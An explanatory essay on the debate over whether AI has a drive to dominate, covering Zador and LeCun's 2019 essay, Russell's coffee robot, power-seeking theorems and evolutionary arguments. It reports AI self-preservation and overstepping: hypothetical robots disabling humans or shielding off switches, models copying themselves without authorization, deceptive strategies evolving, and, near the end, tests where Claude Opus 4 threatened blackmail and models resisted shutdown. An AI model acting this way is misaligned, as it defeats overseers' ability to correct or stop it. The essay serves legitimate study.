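# Anthony Zador's argument that AI has no built-in drive to dominate

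## What Zador and LeCun argued in 2019

Anthony Zador is a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. On 26 September 2019, he and Yann LeCun published a short opinion essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, on Scientific American's blog network. LeCun was then Facebook's chief AI scientist and taught computer science at New York University. Zador and LeCun argued that the urge to survive and dominate others comes from evolution, that intelligence alone does not produce it, and that people therefore greatly overestimate the chance of AI taking over by accident.

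LeCun had already told the BBC that there would be no Terminator scenario, because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, power, reproduction and self-preservation. A 2017 Vanity Fair article described this view, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a transcript of the Facebook thread in which other AI researchers discussed the essay, quotes the passage. The 2019 essay added a biological reason for thinking that such drives would not arise on their own.

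An AI system's *objective function* is the quantity that its designers train or program it to maximize or minimize, such as the score in a game. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what people want. A *survival instinct* is a tendency to stay alive that natural selection has built into an animal's nervous system. A *drive to dominate* is a wish for power over others for its own sake. Someone who seeks power only as a means to another goal does not have the drive in this sense, and much of the later dispute is about that difference.

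The argument then runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and leaves the goal open.
2. In animals, natural selection supplied the goals, survival and reproduction, and wired them in as instincts.
3. AI systems did not pass through natural selection.
4. So an AI system has no survival instinct, and no drive to dominate growing out of one, unless people give it one.
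5. So an AI system would not want to take over.

Zador and LeCun also argued that the fear comes easily because of how humans evolved. Humans descend from often violent primates among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank and have offspring, so people see intelligence and dominance together and assume that one brings the other. In the Scientific American essay, they compared intelligence with horns, which help an animal win a fight but do not make it want to rule.

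### Common ground, and a missing premise

People who fear AI also accept that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals. This claim is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. His best-known illustration is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it converts everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. It needs no lust for power to do this. If intelligence and goals are separate, a machine's intelligence gives no reason to expect it to be either domineering or kind.

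Francis Heylighen, a recent defender of the essay's conclusion, rejects this common ground. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he agrees that drives come from life. An organism has to keep repairing and feeding itself or it dies, and natural selection has turned that need into an urge. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have no such urge because they produce outputs for other people and take their goals from users' prompts. But Heylighen denies that intelligence could work without values. He argues that a mind without them would have to search through an impossibly large number of options (the frame problem), and that language models avoid this because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text.

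That argument supports the same conclusion on different grounds, but it complicates the claim that AI stands outside natural selection. If training on human writing passes on human values, then AI inherits some products of evolution indirectly. Human writing contains a great deal about compassion, but also about fear of death and desire for status, and Heylighen would need separate evidence that the writing about compassion has more influence.

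The larger gap is between the last two steps. The lack of a survival instinct would rule out a desire to take over only if instinct were the sole source of dominating behaviour, and the essay does not argue that it is. The main other possible source is an instrumental goal, which a system pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made this objection in the Facebook thread with his example of a robot that fetches coffee. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, reasons the same way. Asked in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, he answered in terms of subgoals.

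Alex Turner, who was then working on a mathematical theory of power-seeking, objected to the essay's logic in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. Even if evolution leads to a survival instinct, it does not follow that there is no survival instinct without evolution. (He called this error affirming the consequent, but it is usually called denying the antecedent.) The essay's subtitle does fail as a deduction for this reason, but it is more defensible as a judgement of probability. If natural selection is the only process known to have built a survival instinct, a system with another history probably lacks one. This still leaves open what a system without the instinct might do. Turner also thought the essay made at least one good point: people choose an AI system's objective, so why should they choose one that rewards seeking power?

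### Elephants and orangutans

Zador and LeCun suggested that if humans had evolved from elephants or orangutans, the link between intelligence and dominance would look less inevitable, and people might see intelligence as something that helps cooperation. Female Asian elephants, they wrote, live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies or matriarchal leadership. Males live in looser groups and often fight over rank, since only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over access to females. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and added that among humans, too, those who seek power are rarely the smartest.

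The elephants are the best of this evidence. The males and females belong to one species and presumably differ little in intelligence, yet on this account only the males compete hard for rank. So intelligence alone does not determine how much an animal seeks dominance. The example does not apply to all elephants, because older females among African savanna elephants lead family groups and outrank younger ones. The remark about testosterone is weaker, since it rests on a loose correlation across a handful of cases, and spotted hyenas, whose females outrank the males, complicate it.

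Male elephants fight because winning brings matings, which has an implication that Zador and LeCun did not pursue. On that reading, dominance appears where it is advantageous, whatever hormone is involved, so the question about an AI system is whether power would help it achieve its objective. A second limit is that every animal in the sample is a product of natural selection. Comparing elephants with orangutans can show that evolved intelligence comes with more or less appetite for dominance, but it cannot show what intelligence is like without evolution, which is the case at issue.

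In the Facebook thread, LeCun used orangutans to support a stronger claim. He replied to Russell that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and asked how else one could explain the lack of domination behaviour in non-social animals such as orangutans. If he is right, the gap in the essay's last step matters much less, because a machine that sought power only as a means would have a weak drive to get it.

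Turner objected that LeCun claimed too much. Orangutans are some evidence that minds that do not put power first are possible, and even common. But they do not show that instrumental goals are weak, because there are other possible explanations. The orangutan's restraint might not last if its abilities greatly increased, or the animal might have a kind of mind that engineers will find hard to reproduce. Turner also found the wording of the claim unclear. An instrumental goal by definition serves some further objective, so it is unclear what it would mean for the goal to be weaker than the objective it serves.

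Turner then built a better argument from the same material. Some animals, such as humans, seem to have power-seeking drives, and others, such as orangutans, do not. It is therefore possible to design agents of some intelligence that do not seek power, and designers will be trying to do so. Why, then, expect the result to resemble humans rather than orangutans? Turner also saw a weakness in this version. It places all minds on one line from human to orangutan, and he asked which of the two a personal computer is more like. Even so, this version is more useful than LeCun's because it claims only that such a mind is possible and relies on the designers' skill to build it.

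Another participant in that discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the orangutan example. Male orangutans do fight, and occasionally one dies. If even an unusually docile and solitary ape has violent contests, power-seeking may be hard to get rid of. The essay had itself mentioned the fights, so LeCun's "lack of domination behavior" was an overstatement by his own account. But this reply also supports his side a little, because male orangutans compete for mates and an AI system has none to compete for. The fights show how persistent such behaviour is in evolved animals, which Zador and LeCun never denied.

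### Is AI outside natural selection?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disputed the premise that AI did not pass through natural selection. He argued that natural selection does not require DNA, only three conditions set out by the geneticist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. In his view, AI systems meet all three. Companies adapt them to different tasks with different goals. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones, imitating them or reusing their data and designs. Customers and rival firms copy what succeeds.

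*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training a single model to the development of one organism. In this analogy, the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces correspond to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban.

Hendrycks worries that this kind of competition rewards selfish AI agents, even if nobody wants to create them. Suppose one company instructs its agents never to break the law and another instructs its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will generally do better, and other firms will adopt agents like them. Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the biologist's sense, for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, without implying conscious intent.

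He supports the extension beyond biology with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its usual form it reads:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

In this equation, z is the strength of a trait in an individual, such as how far an AI agent will go to avoid replacement, and w is the number of copies or successors the individual leaves. The bars mark averages. The covariance term measures selection, meaning whether individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term measures how successors differ from their predecessors, which for AI includes deliberate redesign by engineers. As Hendrycks says, the equation has no term for genes. It also doesn't determine whether the covariance is positive or negative. Whether resisting replacement helps an AI agent leave successors depends on who or what does the copying.

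*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, is the most developed answer to Hendrycks. It cites Zador and LeCun for the optimists' position and defends a version of it. Boudry and Friederich argue that Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold for dogs as much as for wolves, but breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience by killing aggressive animals or stopping them from reproducing. A population is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By that test current AI is thoroughly domesticated, because GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of starting from the minimal definition of natural selection, which covers breeding, and drawing conclusions that follow only for blind selection. They add that AI designs change by large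 planned leaps and that ideas pass freely between competing firms, which further weakens the analogy with wild populations.

They concede that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, selection could produce the creatures Hendrycks describes. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry even finds it strange that people debating AI risk pay so little attention to selection, given that selection has produced selfish and aggressive organisms.

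Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher think the danger is closer than that. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They doubt that breeding is safe because, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they hold that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. AI developers are also selecting for intelligence, which affects whether humans can keep control, unlike the traits that livestock breeders chose.

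The comparison with bacteria is weaker than it seems, because bacteria that survive an antibiotic go on dividing unaided, whereas a model that a company neglects to delete stays in storage. The comparison applies once AI systems can copy themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give evidence of such copying in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which systems copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities. The abilities still remove one obstacle to the feral case.

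Breeding could also go wrong without any escape, if the breeders misjudge what they are selecting. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris modelled AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how to divide resources among them. If deceiving the human evaluators increases a system's reproductive success beyond what its real capability earns, selection favours both capability and deception. In a model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), people can favour well-behaved AI systems by giving them resources or restoring them after failures, but below a minimum accuracy in directing that help, selection favours no alignment at all. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes experiments in which agents revised their own strategies under competitive pressure, and deceptive strategies emerged, intensified and then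 stabilized.

These results bear on Boudry and Friederich's confident claim that an AI system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness from its breeders, which makes the argument circular. In Harris's model, deception requires no prior selfishness and only has to raise the score and carry over to successors. Boudry's newer reply, in *What Does AI Want?*, is that deception in biology serves the deceiver's own reproduction, while a deployed language model's future propagation does not depend on whom it fools. That seems right for a single conversation but is less clear across successive versions, since developers keep and extend the versions that evaluators like.

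The 2019 essay can still be defended, but not its flat statement that AI never passed through selection. A defender can say that AI has so far been selected by breeding, that breeders do not want domineering machines, and that fooling an evaluator still falls short of wanting power for its own sake. No one in this exchange has shown that selection has already given an AI system a drive to dominate. But Zador and LeCun's answer to why a sentient AI would want to take over the world was "It wouldn’t", with no conditions. The defence works only if people keep control of how AI systems are copied and can tell what they are copying.

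### What the essay concedes

Zador and LeCun argued only against the fear of an accidental AI takeover, which they thought drew attention away from likelier harms. They expected that people would almost certainly weaponize AI, perhaps creating new modes of warfare. They also listed failures in applications that lives depend on. They cited a study predicting that AI may displace 47 percent of US jobs in the long run, and warned that wealth and income inequality may grow without new fiscal policies. They included "unknown unknowns", the unanticipated risks of any new technology, and ranked even these above an inadvertent robot takeover.

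Zador and LeCun wrote that, at worst, armies of superintelligent robots might fight World War III, but under human command. Their concession about weapons weakens that assurance, because they argue that AI has no drive to dominate unless people give it one, and a military may have reasons to want aggressive machines. Boudry and Friederich, who otherwise agree with the essay, point out that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs for viciousness, and those dogs sometimes endanger their owners.

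## Whether a goal alone gives a machine reason to protect itself

When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, Elliot Olds replied that people who worry about AI seeking power do not assume it has an instinct for power. He argued that a generally intelligent system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market will resist shutdown, because it makes no money when it is off. He added that he had never seen LeCun address this point directly. Russell followed with his coffee robot example, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, asked LeCun for his response. LeCun answered, and then Zador did. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

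The idea behind the objection was already a decade old. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro conjectured that advanced AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves and gather resources. In 2012, Bostrom stated the general thesis, *instrumental convergence*, that some things raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better technology and more resources. If the thesis is true, people can predict some of a machine's behavior without knowing its final goal.

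### The coffee robot

Russell stated his example as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a mathematical model of choice. An MDP has states, the actions available in each state, the chances that an action leads from one state to another, and rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an *optimal policy* earns the highest expected reward.

In Russell's MDP, a robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot "will necessarily press that button as part of the optimal solution".

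Russell gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and everything else 0, and the human has a probability p = 0.01 of switching the robot off before the coffee arrives. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − p = 0.99. If pressing the button carries no penalty or risk, pressing it and then fetching the coffee is worth 1, so the robot presses it. It would do the same if p were one in a million, because an optimal policy takes any gain, however small. There is no reward for survival itself, so staying on matters to the robot only because it must be on to fetch the coffee.

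This example refutes the last step of the 2019 argument, the inference that a machine without a survival instinct has no reason to overpower people. But Russell built the result into the example by giving the robot a harmful button it can press without penalty and leaving the human's welfare out of the reward. He wrote that nobody could address his point because it was "a simple mathematical observation", which is true of this MDP. In the Vanity Fair article that LeCun quoted in the thread, Russell had made the much broader claim that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, which one example cannot establish.

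### Retaliation and the force field

Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the optimal solution. Unless the robot is omnipotent, he argued, killing humans carries a considerable risk of retaliation. If q is the chance that retaliation stops the robot before it delivers the coffee, pressing the button is now worth 1 − q, so the robot presses only if q is smaller than p. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.05, pressing is worth 0.95 and the robot leaves the human alone.

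The designers could also subtract a penalty c from the reward for harming anyone. The robot then presses only if

1 − q − c > 1 − p, or equivalently q + c < p.

Since p cannot exceed 1, a penalty as large as the value of the coffee prevents the harm in every version of this example.

So the killing depends on details that Russell fixed in advance. But retaliation is an unreliable protection, because people are most likely to reach for the switch when they have noticed something wrong, and p is then high. If p rises to 0.5 while q stays at 0.05, the robot presses. A more capable robot may also face a lower q. The penalty does not depend on the robot being weak, but it covers only the harms that the designers included.

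Zador wrote that an omnipotent robot would have infinitely many other ways to ensure its survival, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. In the model, the force field hurts nobody, so the penalty c does not apply. The robot is certain to deliver the coffee, and its expected reward is 1 instead of 0.99. But nobody can switch the robot off, and Russell replied that he and others were trying to avoid that too. Zador's alternative supports the more general part of Russell's case, because this robot protects itself without any instinct to do so. A separate penalty for blocking the switch would remove the robot's incentive to block it if the penalty were larger than p.

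Zador concluded that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are probably close to "a set of measure 0", meaning that a scenario picked at random would almost never be one of them. Russell had only made a claim about the MDP as he defined it, and he asked sarcastically whether 2 + 2 then did not equal 4, since the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3.

Zador compared the robot's goal to the problem of finding X and Y such that X + Y = 4. The coffee robot that kills is like the answer X = 642, Y = −638, which is correct but not particularly natural, likely or good. He thought people focus on killing because it is one of the main solutions humans default to. He added that this solution is not particularly common in the natural world and is probably not effective in the long run.

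By this point Russell and Zador were answering different questions. Russell had found the optimal policy in one model, while Zador was estimating how many scenarios have the same solution. That estimate needs some way of weighting the scenarios, which he did not give. Zador was also discussing the destruction of humanity, whereas Russell's button disables one person who might use the switch. Killing everyone could be optimal in almost no scenarios even if disabling one person, or blocking a switch, were optimal quite often. The equation is also an imperfect analogy, because all its solutions are equally correct, while an optimal policy takes whichever option scores highest, even if people find it unnatural.

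### Once the coffee has arrived

LeCun replied that the robot's motive for self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, and its owner can then turn it off. This is correct in Russell's example, because the robot has no more reward to lose after delivery. It is also a reason to prefer machines with short, limited tasks. But the motive lasts throughout the errand, which is when the human might want to intervene. LeCun's point also weakens Zador's, because later retaliation would not deter a robot that has nothing to lose after delivery.

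Many useful tasks have no natural end. Suppose the robot fetches coffee every morning, and each day's cup is worth 99 percent of the previous day's. Every morning there is a 1 percent chance that the human switches it off for good before the coffee arrives. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected total is 0.99 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 cups. If it can disable the human without losing any reward, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The risk of being switched off reduced the expected reward from a single errand by only a hundredth of a cup, but repeated daily it reduces the total by about half. Olds's stock-market system also has an open-ended goal.

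*Fetch The Coffee!*, a 2019 forum post about the debate, contains a better defence of LeCun. Its author argued that Russell's example mixes up two machines. One is a simple coffee carrier. Its programmers have settled nearly everything in advance, and it poses no serious threat. The other is a general-purpose servant that understands spoken requests. It has to work out whose coffee is meant, how much to bring, and that downloading a picture of coffee does not count. The author argued that a machine able to infer all this would probably also infer that the request does not include killing someone.

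One commenter answered that such a servant's objective would be to satisfy requests, and that fetching coffee would only be a means to it. The servant could understand coffee perfectly and still pursue its real objective in a terrible way, for example by breeding creatures that constantly make easy requests. This reply shows that understanding what people want does not guarantee acting on it, but not that machines with that understanding would usually fail to act on it. The post's author had claimed only that some safeguards might come automatically with general intelligence.

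### From one goal to most goals

Turner was still trying to prove instrumental convergence when the debate began. The result appears in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), presented at NeurIPS in 2021. Turner and his colleagues cite Zador and LeCun's essay and the Facebook thread for the possibility that fears about power-seeking come from treating AI systems as if they were human. To test this, they keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

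In a simple example, a machine chooses between "off", which leads to one final state, and "on", which lets it choose among three others. It stays in its final state forever, and its goal depends only on the reward there. If all four rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best state is available through "on" is 3 in 4. With 99 final states available through "on", it would be 99 in 100.

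Turner and colleagues do not need to assume random rewards. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 9 falls on the "off" state in 6 of them and on a state reached through "on" in the other 18. The theorem uses "most" in this sense. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. If the remaining outcomes do not overlap with either set, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

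This version of the theorem applies to agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent cannot leave, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes, so avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

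Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest expected total reward obtainable from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The discount rate γ determines how much weight later rewards get, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a permanent off state has power 1/2, and a state that offers a choice among three final states has power 3/4. But more power is not always better for a given goal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

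The theorem is close to the calculation needed to test Zador's remark about measure zero. In environments of this kind, optimal policies avoid shutdown for most reward functions. But the theorem does not count the reward functions that favour killing people, so it does not refute Zador's claim. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents when future rewards are weighted heavily, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others.

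Turner and colleagues also limit the result to optimal policies in finite MDPs, and note that trained systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their surroundings. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than choosing blindly from all its rearrangements, although Turner and colleagues think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

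### Does counting reward functions predict behaviour?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem gives little support to fears of catastrophe. Resisting shutdown matters most if a machine is already trying to do something terrible, and the theorem does not show that a machine would try to do that. He also objects to reasoning from rearranged rewards. An agent that values the off state most will switch itself off, even if most rearrangements of its values would have kept it running. Predicting anything from the rearrangements requires knowing how likely training is to produce each one.

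His most original objection replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the small case above, suppose the machine can choose among five Dreamland states or three states behind "on". The best state is then in Dreamland five times out of eight. If the counting argument is sound, people can contain most agents by offering them Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour, and the argument about shutdown is weak for the same reason.

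The Dreamland example shows how much the result depends on the way the modeller divides the world into states. It is not evidence that machines would accept being switched off, because a machine in Dreamland is still running and making choices.

Turner's own view of the work has changed. In his review of the debate on his website, TurnTrout, he called the discussion "really, really confused". He wrote that the participants should have debated the probability that seeking power is optimal, or that an AI system learns to seek it, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective. This would have helped with the coffee robot, where Russell and Zador never compared p with q or said how likely any reward function was.

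According to a later note above the review, reward functions should not be treated as goals. In reinforcement learning, rewards control how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. They shape the trained system, but that does not mean the system tries to obtain reward. LeCun had said in the Facebook thread that AI systems of the time were trained in advance to optimize an objective and then carried out their task without regard to that objective.

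Turner (2024) went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, writing that because of this mistake he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" and calling himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. To show how counting misleads, he borrowed an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. Almost all the functions that fit its training examples get new sums wrong, yet networks trained on such examples do learn to solve new ones. Training does not select functions at random, and there is no reason to think it selects goals at random either.

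These criticisms undermine the step from the theorem to real AI systems, but they do not affect Russell's example, because his robot is defined as planning to get its reward. Turner also excluded systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and he still worried about people directing agents at large projects. It remains uncertain how often training produces a system that plans towards a goal, and what that goal is.

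### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that goals are random. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Before the draw, every possible outcome has the same expected value to her, and the values are independent of each other. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. If the choice is between accepting shutdown and preventing it, random desires alone do not make her more likely to prefer one over the other.

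In more complex decisions, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards choices that allow more choices later, and in many cases towards keeping her current desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Like Turner and colleagues, he finds a bias towards keeping options open, but he denies that it amounts to a drive to survive. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, Sia is much more likely to play than to take the safe option if her desires are random.

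The example assumes that a machine has no more choices to make once it has safely survived. But a machine that stays on usually has more options than one that is off, and in those cases Gallow's bias favors self-preservation. He accepts that this can happen but insists that it depends on the particular decision.

Gallow also argues that Bostrom conflates what would be useful to have with what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow reach his goals, but he does not try to become a billionaire because the time required and the risk of failure are too great. If Sia's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery. The same applies to the coffee robot if pressing the button takes time. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning also needs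 an account of what it means to promote a goal.

None of this refutes Russell's MDP, in which the goal is known and pressing the button carries no penalty. But it counts against his claim about "any goal whatsoever", since an agent's only goal could be its own destruction. The bias Gallow accepts most readily, toward keeping one's desires, may still make an off switch harder to use, because an agent with that bias may resist if people want to shut it down to change its desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even that bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

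## Whether designers would keep dangerous behaviour out

The penalty restrains the coffee robot only if its designers include it, and LeCun thought they obviously would. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that Russell's worry belonged to a fantasy world where people smart enough to design superintelligent machines would be foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He added that cars without brakes would kill people too, but nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

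### Brakes, updates and protector robots

LeCun proposed several layers of defence. Designers would put safeguard terms in the machine's objective from the start and keep the ability to add more if it misbehaved in unforeseen ways. He expected this to be much easier than governing people, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while laws and schooling influence human motives only from outside. If that failed, the machine would still be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. People could also build a second machine solely to neutralize the first. LeCun thought the second machine would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

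Zador's version of the second machine was a "protector robot" whose only objective would be to stop other robots from killing humans. Protectors would be at least as well armed as the coffee robots, which would increase the risk of retaliation. He already thought this risk made killing a poor strategy. Russell called the idea terrifying and said the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors would be armed and might have the wrong objectives. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems.

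Protector robots would leave part of Russell's problem unsolved. A protector whose only objective is to prevent killings has no reason to intervene when another robot blocks its own off switch, because blocking the switch kills nobody. The protector also has a reason to avoid being shut down itself, since its job never ends. LeCun's rule about specialized machines is doubtful here too, because a machine that must counter anything a general system might try does not have a narrow task.

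Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a robot capable of killing without teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough. His objection applies even to sensible designers, who could all want safeguards and still release a machine whose safeguards fail in situations they had not thought of.

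### Facebook's clicks and the fossil-fuel companies

Russell said that people already build machines with the wrong objectives "all the time". One of his examples was social media software that selects whatever content gets the most clicks. The standard method in AI assumes that the designer knows the right objective and can specify it in advance.

LeCun, who worked at Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had stopped when the objective turned out to be wrong. The platform wasn't especially intelligent, but it reached billions of people for hours every day, and capable engineers had still given it a bad objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable because, in his view, no one can predict every effect of a set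 of incentives, so people correct the bad effects as they emerge.

Both men could use the example. The mistake counts against LeCun's claim that only fools would give a powerful system the wrong objective, while the correction supports his claim that people can fix such an objective. But Facebook's software could not resist the fix. A machine that tried to keep its objective unchanged, an instrumental goal Bostrom described, might resist. LeCun recognized that they differed on this point. He doubted that anyone would accidentally produce a system that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify.

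LeCun also wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with the example of climate change. Nobody created corporations to endanger humanity, but he described them as maximizers of a fixed objective, profit. He said fossil-fuel companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and run a campaign that outwitted everyone else. This is a good counterexample to LeCun's statement because the harm was a side effect, but it is weaker evidence about machines. Corporations consist of people with evolved motives, so their conduct cannot show how a machine without such motives would pursue an objective.

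Russell's remedy was to stop building machines that treat their objective as certain. A machine that is unsure what people value would leave alone the parts of the world whose value is unclear. LeCun preferred objectives that people can update. Handlers could train part of such an objective through ordinary interaction, much as parents teach children.

### How much risk to accept

Bengio suggested that they might still disagree because LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of fixing misaligned objectives, while Russell would not take the remaining risk. The figure was Bengio's own. At those odds, if failure meant the death of eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives.

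Bengio was also concerned about the power of AI agents. When only individual humans had bad objectives, the damage stayed limited and local. More capable agents can more easily exploit gaps between the rules and what people want, and each mistake does more harm, so there may be little time to react. This is an objection to LeCun's reliance on correcting problems as they appear. Bengio worried too that someone greedy for power would deliberately release dangerous AI, which no safeguard in a well-designed system would prevent.

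Zador agreed that alignment is important and "not a solved problem". He expected AI to have profound and partly harmful consequences, as other technologies had. Better food production, for example, contributed to obesity, and social media disrupted politics in ways that surprised him. He considered robots that dominate or trample humans a distraction from much more serious issues, though he allowed that "killer robots" might serve as a metaphor for all the frightening possibilities. His concession that alignment is unsolved weakens the essay's reassurance, because if nobody yet knows how to give a machine the intended values, people could also give it a drive to dominate by mistake.

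LeCun has changed his mind less than Bengio. He now chairs AMI Labs, which works on systems that learn to predict how the world responds to actions. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he expects AI to act as a staff of research assistants, some of them better than scientists at solving problems, and says "we will still be their boss". Axios quotes him in *Here's how AI could kill us all* as saying that any estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is a wild guess, but that one is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

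LeCun wants to build systems that would take a target state and search for actions that reach it. Russell's argument is more relevant to these systems than to the software of 2019, which LeCun said could not pursue an objective after training. Bengio, by contrast, founded LawZero in 2025, a nonprofit trying to develop AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition, according to Axios, found that current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

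### Do language models resist shutdown?

By 2025 researchers could test part of the dispute, because language models had begun to work as agents that use software tools. In one experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 fictional emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the testers had prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions and had left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail.

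In a simpler experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026) describes the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered its rate to 2 percent.

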